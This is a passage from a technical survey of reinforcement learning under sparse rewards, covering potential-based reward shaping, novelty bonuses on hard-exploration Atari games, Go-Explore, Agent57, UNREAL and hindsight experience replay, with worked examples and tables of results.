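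Ng and colleagues tested their bonus on a square grid in which the agent walked from one corner to the opposite one and lost 1 point per step. Each move went the intended way 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that an attempted step towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the optimal value of each state. The agent learned fastest with this potential, but a potential half as large also helped.

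In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If the direct walk to the goal takes 40 steps, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. This potential again sped up learning, and a more finely tuned one did better still. In both grids, the designers could approximate the value function well with simple arithmetic, which is rarely possible in larger tasks.

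### Machine A with a potential

For the ten pulls of Machine A, a natural potential is the number of correct pulls so far, with γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end. The table compares the resulting bonuses with a plain bonus of 1 for each correct pull.

| | Correct pull, 1st to 9th | Wrong pull, 1st to 9th | Tenth pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 1 | 0 | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | number of correct pulls |
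| Potential-based bonus | 1 | 0 | minus the number of earlier correct pulls | 0 |

The agent earns the same amount from the first nine pulls under both schemes. On the tenth pull, the agent with the potential-based bonus loses everything it has collected, whichever lever it pulls.

The plain bonus reveals the whole sequence in one episode. It also helps an agent that looks only at each episode's total reward, because an episode with nine correct pulls now earns more than an episode with one. The bonus isn't potential-based, since the agent keeps it at the end, but it does no harm here because the sequence that earns the most bonuses is also the one that wins.

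The potential-based bonus doesn't change the average policy-gradient update for a learner that uses full returns. In a failed episode, the return from any pull onwards is minus the number of correct pulls before it. That number depends only on the past, so it acts as a baseline. Unlike a good baseline, it adds noise before the first success, making updates that would otherwise be zero fluctuate around zero. A potential closer to the true values would reduce the noise later on. But if the learner already subtracts an accurate value estimate, the bonus cancels out of the update.

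A one-step learner gets help in its first episode if it adjusts its policy by the TD error and all its value estimates start at zero. During the first nine pulls, the error is 1 after a correct pull and 0 after a wrong one, so the policy moves towards the correct levers even if the episode ends in failure. The tenth pull gets no such guidance, but an agent that has the other nine right has only two levers left to try.

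This guidance fades as the value estimates improve. Once they are accurate, each one equals the original value minus the potential, and the TD error becomes

δ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the same error as without the bonus, so the potential guides a one-step learner only while its estimates are still wrong.

### The same effect from better starting values

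Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this connection exact. He compared two Q-learners. One receives the bonus. The other receives no bonus, but each of its estimates Q(s, a) starts higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, the error for the learner with the bonus is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The learner with the higher starting values already has Φ(s′) in its estimate for the next state and Φ(s) in its estimate for the present one, so its error is the same expression. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount at every step. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so they also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual rules, such as always taking the action with the highest estimate, or doing so except for an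 occasional random choice.

Wiewiora therefore advised designers who can list the states in a table to set the starting values instead of changing the reward. He thought the bonus might still be useful when the states are continuous, such as the angles of a robot's joints. The result also extends to learners with eligibility traces.

A potential is therefore a first guess at the values, which the learner gradually replaces with what it learns, so the scale of the potential matters. In Machine A, using the number of correct pulls as the potential gives starting values of up to 9, although no sequence is worth more than 1. When a Q-learner with these values first wins, it lowers its estimate for the last pull. Near misses it hasn't tried still have starting values of 8 or 9, so a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate leaves the winning sequence to test them. Dividing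 the potential by ten keeps every starting value below 1, and a win then raises the estimate for the last pull.

Wiewiora pointed out that a learner whose estimates start below the true values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal at all. With optimistic starting values and no chance events, the time grows only polynomially. Even that helps little in Machine A, which has 1,023 states because every sequence of earlier pulls is a separate state. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues note in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that learning speed depends on both the idea behind the potential and its scale, and that finding a good combination takes extra trials.

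Discounting makes it harder to choose a potential, because adding a constant to the potential changes the bonus at every step. If an agent is 150 steps from its goal, with γ = 0.99 and a potential equal to minus the distance, a step towards the goal earns 0.99 × (−149) + 150 = 2.49. A step away also earns 0.99 × (−151) + 150 = 0.51. The optimal policy is still to go straight to the goal, but an agent that has just started learning receives a positive reward if it steps away first.

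Adding 75 to every potential except the one at the end corrects the signs. The step towards the goal now earns 1.74, and the step away earns −0.24. However, the last position before the goal now has a potential of 74, so the step into the goal brings a bonus of −74. In Wiewiora's terms, this raises all the starting values by 75, which makes them too high, and learning has to bring them down.

### Reward horizon

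The 1999 theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus is safe, but not that it helps. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) tried to explain when a shaping reward speeds up learning. Their explanation used the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. More precisely, a task has a reward horizon of H if an agent in any state on the optimal path can find the best next action by looking only at the rewards of the next H steps. The difference between good and bad choices must also be large enough relative to the randomness in the rewards to show up in a reasonable number of trials.

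They proved a bound on the number of episodes that a simple algorithm needs. In each new state, the algorithm tries every way of behaving for the next H steps, keeps the best first action and moves on. The bound grows exponentially with H and only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states that a good policy visits. It does not depend on how many other states the task contains.

Machine A has a reward horizon of ten without a bonus. A plain bonus for each correct pull shortens it to one, so the agent can test the two levers at each of the ten positions in 20 tries instead of searching 1,024 sequences. The potential-based bonus also shortens the horizon to one, even though it adds up to zero over the episode. This is because a learner that looks one step ahead does not count the loss at the end against the earlier pulls.

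A potential can also remove a delay, such as the 500 idle steps in Machine B. Suppose γ = 1 and the designer sets each state's potential to its optimal value, which is 1 at the start and after the left lever is pulled, and 0 after the right lever is pulled. The agent then loses 1 point as soon as it pulls the right lever and loses nothing by pulling the left. Klassen notes that this potential makes the optimal value of every state zero. On average, the best action in a state then earns nothing, and any worse action loses points immediately. But the designer has to know which lever is better to set this potential.

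Laud and DeJong tested their idea on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They took a shaping reward that had worked well in their earlier research and varied how often the agent received it. When the agent had to wait, it received the average reward for the whole interval. They then counted the episodes until the walker first averaged 11 metres.

| Shaping reward given | Episodes to reach 11 metres |
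|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Each result is an average over ten runs. This is a well-designed test of delay because only the timing of the shaping reward changed. But going from 5 actions to 15 less than doubled the learning time, so ordinary Q-learning was far less sensitive to the horizon than the exponential bound suggests. The experiment is also weak evidence about shaping rewards in general, because Laud and DeJong started from one they knew to be good. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reported the same pattern in a grid world with chance events.

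Littman (2022) revisited why some rewards lead to the same behaviour faster than others. He recommended keeping a measure of the horizon short and making the action gap large. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the alternatives. A potential-based bonus cannot widen this gap, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. A designer who wants a wider gap has to use another kind of bonus, which lacks the general guarantee.

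### How much prior knowledge can save

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked how many episodes a designer's knowledge can save. They observed that exploration theorists recommend bonuses for rarely visited states, while many practitioners design a helpful reward instead. They explained the practitioners' choice by noting that even the best general method of exploration must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once, and that knowledge of the task can rule out many of those visits.

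They assumed that the designer can supply a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal value of each state, accurate to within a factor β:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, uses the estimate in two ways. It makes the exploration bonus larger in states that the designer rates highly, and it caps the agent's own value estimates at βṼ(s). The cap lets the agent skip any branch whose most optimistic value is lower than what the agent can get elsewhere. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on the right. Without guidance, it explores nearly all of the maze, but a good estimate lets it ignore the left half.

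Gupta and colleagues proved a bound on regret, the total reward an agent loses by having to learn instead of acting optimally from the start. The fastest-growing term in the bound increases with the square root of the number of episodes and depends only on the states that the estimate could not rule out. The term for ruling out the other states grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Their numerical experiments agreed with the analysis.

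This is firmer support than a few successful examples, but for a somewhat different method. Unlike Randløv and Alstrøm's method, UCBVI-Shaped does not add the estimate to the reward, and the proof covers tasks whose states fit in a table. The assumption can also be very hard to meet when the only reward is for winning. In Machine A, the optimal value is 1 as long as every pull so far has been correct and 0 after any mistake. An estimate within any fixed factor of it must be positive in the first case and zero in the second, which already reveals the sequence. The main theorem requires only the upper limit, so Ṽ may overestimate the value of hopeless states, but then the agent can rule out fewer of them.

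Gupta and colleagues also report that practitioners rarely use potential-based bonuses. Most tune a bonus by hand and accept that it may change the optimal policy, as the Dota 2 team did with its shaped rewards. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that a well-designed shaping reward can make learning much faster, but a naive one can conflict with the desired behaviour and make performance erratic unless it is carefully tuned.

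### Bonuses that change during training

The 1999 proof requires a fixed potential, but many later methods use bonuses that change as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, August 2026) compares twelve families of such methods. Some derive the potential from the agent's own value estimates, while others use advice from people or large pre-trained models.

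Bahrpeyma separates methods that add a bonus to the task's reward from those that replace the reward, for example with a model of human preferences. The classical guarantee applies directly only to added bonuses, so methods that replace the reward, or that change the agent's policy directly, need separate proofs.

The telescoping sum shows what can go wrong when the potential changes. Write Φₜ for the potential in use at step t. The sum still cancels if each bonus is γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ), because the next bonus subtracts exactly the potential that this one added. If the program uses the current potential for both states, every step leaves a remainder of

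γᵗ⁺¹ [Φₜ(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)]

The remainders depend on which states the agent visits and when, so they can change which policy earns the most. A similar mismatch can arise when a learner trains again on old steps from a replay buffer. If it keeps their original bonuses, it may combine bonuses from different potentials, which no longer cancel.

Even a bonus that cancels correctly can interfere with learning if it changes quickly, because the learner's value estimates have to keep adjusting to it. Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved how the speed of these changes affects the stability of learning. This question is particularly important for exploration bonuses, which have to shrink as new states become familiar.

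## Rewards for novelty in hard-exploration games, 2013 to 2021

When no designer knows what progress looks like, a bonus for novelty can take the place of a shaping reward. The agent then learns from the sum

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ is the bonus and β sets the bonus's weight. Researchers tested many such bonuses on Atari video games, above all on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Optimism and curiosity

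Early theoretical work on exploration was optimistic about untried actions. R-max, published by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2002, assumes that any action it has tried only a few times in a state leads to the highest possible reward, and plans the best route under that assumption. The route either earns a nearly optimal reward or leads to an action the agent knows too little about, and the agent runs out of such actions after a limited number of tries. E3, a slightly older algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, relies on a similar argument. Both reach near-optimal behaviour in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

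Later methods reduce the optimism gradually. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give the example of a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman, which adds a bonus to every value estimate:

V(s) = maxₐ [R̂(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] + β/√N(s, a)]

Here R̂ is the average reward so far, and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. The square root makes the bonus shrink at the same rate as the error in the average. If a lever wins half the time, the standard error of its observed win rate is 0.05 after 100 pulls and 0.005 after 10,000. A bonus of 1/N would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 over the same pulls. This is much smaller than the error, so the agent could abandon a good lever after some bad luck. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks this fast can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

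In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed making an agent curious by rewarding it for the errors of its own model of the world. In another paper that year, he rewarded improvement in the model instead. If eₙ is the model's error on some event and eₙ₊₁ is its error after one more observation, the reward is eₙ − eₙ₊₁. The agent then earns nothing from events it can already predict or can never learn to predict. Measuring this improvement takes a lot of computation, and most later work used simpler bonuses.

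### Montezuma's Revenge

In 2013, Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play dozens of Atari 2600 games. Two years later, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, reached human level on many of them but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge.

The player in this game starts on a platform in an underground room. To earn the first points, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and from there to a ledge, climb down again, get past a rolling skull and climb up to a key. The player loses a life by falling or touching the skull. DQN explored with the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action a small share of the time and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Until the first reward, the agent depends on chance to complete the whole sequence, as in Machine A.

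DQN scored zero partly because it failed to learn from rare successes. Burda, Edwards and colleagues report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. At that rate, it would find the key roughly a hundred times in a training run as long as DQN's. Later learners without an exploration bonus reliably averaged about 2,500 points. Later rewards in the game are also hundreds of steps apart, even under perfect play.

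Pitfall, another Atari game, is even harder. It has only 32 positive rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. Ordinary agents learn to stand still or to walk back and forth near the start.

### Counting states that never recur

An Atari screen rarely repeats exactly, so a plain count is almost always zero. Bellemare and colleagues instead derived a count from a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ sightings of that screen among n̂ in total, then

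ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If a screen appears 4 times in the first 100, ρ is 4/100, ρ′ is 5/101, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of 4. A model that generalizes also raises the probability of similar screens, so an unseen screen that resembles familiar ones can have a pseudo-count above zero.

The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and 0.005 after 100 sightings. With it, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues also mixed the full return into the Q-learning target, which improved results with and without the bonus. This change addresses delay, so the bonus alone doesn't explain the score.

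They then added the bonus to A3C, a policy-gradient method, on 60 games. The bonus reduced the number of games on which A3C failed to score at least 50 per cent better than random play from 15 to 10. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) extended the method to neural networks and noted the complication that the theory requires the density model to learn more and more slowly over time.

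### Prediction error and the noise problem

A prediction model's errors can also measure novelty, because they are usually largest in places the agent has rarely visited. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) used these errors as a bonus on 14 Atari games. The bonus lowered the score on one of them, Q*bert. The model could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game's surroundings, so nearly every state earned about the same bonus.

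Prediction errors also stay high wherever events are random. Schmidhuber's example was a television showing white noise. An agent rewarded for prediction errors could watch it forever, so researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Bonuses based on counts have the same problem, since every new screen of noise is different from all earlier ones.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to make the agent ignore whatever its actions cannot influence and does not affect it, such as leaves moving in a breeze. Their first network converts each state s into a list of features, φ(s). It trains by guessing, from the features of two successive states, which action the agent took between them. The leaves don't help with this guess, so the network has no reason to represent them. A second network predicts the next state's features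 from the current features and the action. The bonus is its squared error:

rⁱ = c‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and c is a constant.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room map from the shooting game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest within 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, A3C learned to find it in every run with the bonus and in none without it. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus succeeded in two-thirds of the runs, while a version that predicted raw pixels never did. They then replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise in the 270-step task. The feature-based agent still scored perfectly, but the pixel-based agent did much worse than before. This result is direct evidence that the features filter out irrelevant noise, although each method had only three runs.

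Without any extrinsic reward, the same kind of agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It learned to avoid or kill enemies because dying early would have kept it from seeing new parts of the level. It never got past a pit that requires 15 to 20 specific key presses to cross.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues gave the prediction model a different question to answer. A target network with random weights, which never change, converts each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, f̂, trains to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is its remaining error:

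rⁱ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target network's outputs are meaningless numbers, but they are always the same for the same screen, so chance events in the game cannot make them unpredictable. Prediction errors remain large mainly on screens unlike those in the training data.

Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation (RND) with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen's features, keeping the rest of the method the same. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points, the next-screen bonus averaged 400, and an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497. The agent with the next-screen bonus eventually moved back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had added sticky actions, a standard test condition in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action, so the agent could never predict whether another step near a doorway would take it into the next room. Pathak and colleagues'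 features might not solve this problem, because the uncertain outcome is the agent's own position.

RND also calculated returns differently for the two kinds of reward. The return from bonuses continued past the end of a game, so an agent that died lost only the time needed to get back to where it had been. The return from the game's own points stopped at the end of each game, because otherwise the agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and repeated the process. RND estimated the two returns separately, which allowed a different discount factor for each. Raising the factor for the game's points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, so RND's success depended on a longer horizon as well as on the bonus.

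The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level but finished the level only occasionally. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. To finish, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them earlier for immediate points. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus was enough to explore the effects of short-term decisions, but not of decisions that had to be coordinated over a long time.

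RND is still vulnerable to another kind of noise. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built a maze in which every piece of wall changes colour at random at each step. The output of RND's target is fixed for each screen, but almost every screen in this maze is new. The RND agent did not explore the maze, because it could keep seeing new colours by stepping back and forth between two positions. An agent that used features like those of Pathak and colleagues explored each branch and then turned back to try another.

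### Losing the frontier and the way back

A bonus based on long-term novelty shrinks as the agent collects it. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Mario, and it covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After further training on the third level with only the bonus as reward, it covered 98. It had already learned to predict the area before a difficult spot, so it received almost no reward there, and its policy slowly got worse.

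Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, described a related failure that they called detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, happens to turn east, and explores the whole east maze. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers a bonus, but the agent has used up the bonuses along the path to it. The agent may also have forgotten the way, because training on new data can overwrite what a neural network learned earlier.

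They called a second failure derailment. An agent may have learned how to reach a promising place, but the random actions it takes to explore can throw it off course before it arrives. If the route requires 200 exact actions and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of taking a wrong action at each step, it arrives in only about 13 per cent of its attempts (0.99²⁰⁰).

Go-Explore avoids both problems by storing the places it has found. It reduces each screen to an 11 × 8 grey image with a few brightness levels, and treats screens that produce the same small image as one cell. An archive holds every cell found so far and the best route to it. The program then repeats four steps:

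1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. It returns to that cell by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive and replaces old routes with better ones.

This phase handles exploration without a neural network, but it produces only a fixed list of actions, which would fail if the game changed slightly. A second phase therefore trains a network to match or beat the recorded route's score while the game includes random disturbances. Training starts near the end of the route to shorten the delay before the reward, and the starting point moves back as the network succeeds.

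The final networks averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge without any knowledge specific to the game. The best earlier methods had averaged about 11,500, and human experts averaged 34,900. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by the player's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to 666,474. In most of the first-phase runs that completed the first level, the agent also found a bug that let it collect gems in the treasure room indefinitely. The researchers removed the routes that used this bug before training the networks.

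Researchers debated whether restoring saved states made the comparison unfair, since most competing agents had to play from the start and cope with randomness throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that most applications train in simulators anyway. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues also tested a version that never restores a state. It trains a policy to travel back to a chosen cell and averaged 97,728 points. The method can therefore work without resets, although this version used game-specific cells.

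Another test of Go-Explore used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, and received a reward only for success. A standard policy-gradient method found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did an agent with a count-based bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found successful routes with one-fiftieth as much experience, and the networks trained on them succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. Because the bonus agent and Go-Explore used the same cells, this is a strong comparison between giving a bonus and remembering and returning to cells, but only Go-Explore could restore saved states.

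An archive helps most when many routes lead to the same cell, which never happens in Machine A.

### A bonus that renews itself

Never Give Up responds to fading bonuses by making part of the bonus start afresh in every episode. The agent stores the features of each state it visits and empties this memory when the episode ends. The episodic part of the bonus is

rᵉᵖⁱˢᵒᵈⁱᶜ = 1/(√ΣK + 0.001)

where K measures how similar the current state is to a stored one, and the sum covers its nearest neighbours in memory. K is 1 for an exact match and about 0.001 for a state at the usual distance between neighbours. With ten neighbours, the bonus is therefore about 9.9 if all of them are at the usual distance and 0.32 if all are exact matches. The features come from a network that guesses the agent's actions, as in Pathak and colleagues' method, so they filter out colours and other details that the agent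 cannot control.

A second factor, α, measures novelty over the whole of training by the normalized RND error:

rⁱ = rᵉᵖⁱˢᵒᵈⁱᶜ × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The multiplier never falls below 1, so the agent still earns a bonus once per episode for visiting a familiar room, which gives it a reason to pass through such rooms on its way to new ones.

A permanent bonus would also keep distracting the agent from the game's score. Badia and colleagues therefore trained one network to represent 32 policies with different weights β on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 maximizes only the game's score but benefits from what the network learns through exploration. On the simple game Pong, where a perfect score is 21, the agent scored −9.4 with a single exploring policy and 19.6 with 32 policies.

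Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall, the first positive score on that game without demonstrations, hand-made features or restored states. It crossed 14 rooms before receiving its first reward. It averaged 10,400 on Montezuma's Revenge, where its most exploratory policy outscored the one that pursued only points. Badia and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of credit assignment over very long stretches of play. In their account, the points-only policy could not learn how early actions led to much later rewards, even though the exploratory policy had found those rewards.

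*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a controller that chooses among the 32 policies based on the points each has recently earned. Each policy combines a value of β with a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999, so the controller adjusts both exploration and horizon to each game. Separate networks estimate the values of points and bonuses. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set.

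The last game Agent57 mastered was Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end and includes a penalty for every missed gate. This took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. Skiing is mainly a problem of delay and credit assignment, and a version of the agent with the same kind of controller but no exploration bonus did better on it. That version beat the human benchmark on 54 of the 57 games. The three it missed were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, all well-known hard-exploration games.

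| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| No bonus (Burda and colleagues) | 2,497 | 0 |
| Next-screen prediction error | 400 | 0 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 |
| Never Give Up | 10,400 | 8,400 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 18,756 |
| Go-Explore, restored states, no game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, no restored states, game knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |

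These scores are not directly comparable because the agents trained on very different amounts of experience and Agent57 played without sticky actions, which Ecoffet and colleagues consider an easier condition.

### Bonuses compared on the same learner

Papers that introduced new bonuses often also used new networks, longer training or different discount factors, so a higher score could have had several causes. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) changed only the bonus, using Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, as the learner in every test. Recent bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or the wider set of hard-exploration games. On easier games, some did worse than ε-greedy exploration.

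The team's longer version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), found that bonuses that helped on Montezuma's Revenge brought little improvement across the wider set of Atari games. It suggested that the recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge might be due more to changes in network architecture than to better exploration, and that good results on a single game had hidden the real pace of progress.

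This is a fairer test of the bonuses than comparing published records, but it covers only one learner. Burda and colleagues also kept the learner fixed, and RND clearly beat the agent without a bonus on three of six hard games. It made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and neither agent scored on Pitfall. The results for Agent57 without a bonus fit the same pattern. These studies suggest that a bonus can be decisive in a few games where rewards are very hard to find, but is a poor default for the rest.

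A bonus for uncertainty about the return may be more widely useful than one for novelty. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) trained several value functions and used their disagreement as a measure of this uncertainty. A new screen that is irrelevant to the score should therefore earn little bonus. On 49 Atari games, the method had higher mean and median scores than other bonus-based methods that used the same kind of update.

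### Hard-exploration games since 2021

After Agent57, the main problem was how much experience these methods needed. In 2022, Steven Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind presented an agent that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames. Agent57 had needed 200 times as many. By 2025, reaching that benchmark was no longer an open problem, even on Montezuma's Revenge.

Research on the bonuses continued after 2021. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identified two weaknesses in RND. The random network needs suitable starting weights, and the bonus disappears as the second network learns to imitate the random one. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent and its decline easier to analyse. The analysis assumes that different states have independent distributions,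 an assumption that may not hold when a neural network produces them. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a bonus based on the errors of a group of predictors.

Language models made it possible to reward discoveries that seem useful as well as new. In 2023, Martin Klissarov and colleagues had a language model compare short messages from NetHack, a large dungeon game, and trained a reward on its preferences. In 2024, Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune replaced Go-Explore's hand-written rules with a language model, using it to choose which states to keep and return to. These methods can ignore a television showing random noise because the model has learned from human text that noise rarely matters, but they depend on that knowledge being right for the game.

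A language model can also play directly. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a game that takes people many hours, with help from software that gave it information about the game's state. It had no exploration bonus during play, but its pretraining had given it a good idea of which actions were worth trying. Training language models with outcome rewards relies on the same advantage.

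## Auxiliary tasks and substitute goals, 2016 to 2018

From 2016, researchers found ways for agents to learn more from failed attempts. A robot arm that fails to put a block in a box has still moved the block somewhere, and an agent that finds no reward in a maze has still seen how the view changes as it walks. Novelty bonuses use such experience mainly to send the agent somewhere new. The newer methods gave the agent extra tasks, or treated whatever it had achieved as if that had been the goal.

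### UNREAL

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) added three auxiliary tasks to A3C and called the resulting agent UNREAL. All three tasks train the network that the main policy uses to interpret the screen.

In the first task, pixel control, the program divides the middle of the screen into 400 small squares and learns a separate policy for changing the pixels in each square as much as possible. Turning a corner or walking up to an object changes many pixels, so the network learns how actions affect the view even before the first extrinsic reward. The agent never acts on these policies, so they don't lead it to a reward and only help it learn faster once it has found one.

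The second task, reward prediction, addresses the rarity of rewards. The network predicts from three successive frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples for this task come from moments just before a reward, however rare those moments are in play. Nothing else uses the predictions, so the skewed sampling cannot bias the policy or the value function.

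The third task, value replay, deals with delay. It trains the value function again on stretches of the last 2,000 steps, which carries rewards back to earlier states with less new play. The network then minimises a weighted sum of four errors:

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_PC + λ_RP L_RP

The subscripts stand for value replay, pixel control and reward prediction, and the sum covers the 400 squares.

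On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes and arenas, UNREAL averaged 87 per cent of expert human performance, compared with 54 per cent for A3C. On average, UNREAL reached A3C's best score in a tenth as many steps. Jaderberg and colleagues describe UNREAL's final score as more than double A3C's, which is true of the median (92 against 45 per cent) but not of the mean. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean score was 880 per cent of human performance. The median was 250 per cent, so a few games with very high scores account for much of the mean.

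Adding any one of the auxiliary tasks improved on A3C, and combining them did better still. On three Labyrinth levels, the team also compared pixel control with simpler ways of training the network on images. Reproducing the current image sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better, and learning to control the changes worked best. The team suspected that reproducing the image trained the network mostly on irrelevant scenery, because rewarding objects are rarely in view.

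These results are good evidence that auxiliary tasks help an agent learn from infrequent rewards, but weaker evidence that they help it learn from outcome rewards. In the Labyrinth mazes, for example, the agent earned 1 point for each apple and 10 for reaching the goal, and could then set off for the goal again in the same episode.

### Hindsight experience replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) compares standard reinforcement learning to a hockey player who shoots wide to the right of the net and concludes only that the shot missed. The player could also conclude that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

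To learn in this way, an agent needs a policy and a value function that take the goal as an extra input, so that Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a, g). After each episode, the program stores every step twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the agent reached, and recalculates the rewards for the second copy. The goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions cause, so the second copy is still accurate. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen for a different goal, as Q-learning can.

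Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent loses 1 point per step until the row matches a given target. Suppose the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1011.

| Bit flipped | Row afterwards | Reward for target 1011 | Reward for target 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2nd | 1100 | −1 | −1 |
| 4th | 1101 | −1 | −1 |
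| 2nd | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

Every step counts equally as a failure under the original target, but the last step counts as a success under the substitute target 1001, so the agent learns that flipping the second bit turns 1101 into 1001. Because one network handles all targets, this also improves the agent's behaviour for targets it has never reached.

DQN alone solved this task only for rows of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible states. With relabelling, it easily solved rows of up to 50 bits, which have about a quadrillion. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that an exploration bonus would not help with long rows because they have far too many states to visit.

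The bit task and Machine A both have one success among exponentially many failures. In the bit task, the agent sees the target and only has to learn how to reach it. Relabelling could also teach an agent on Machine A to produce any requested sequence of pulls, but nobody can tell it which sequence earns the reward.

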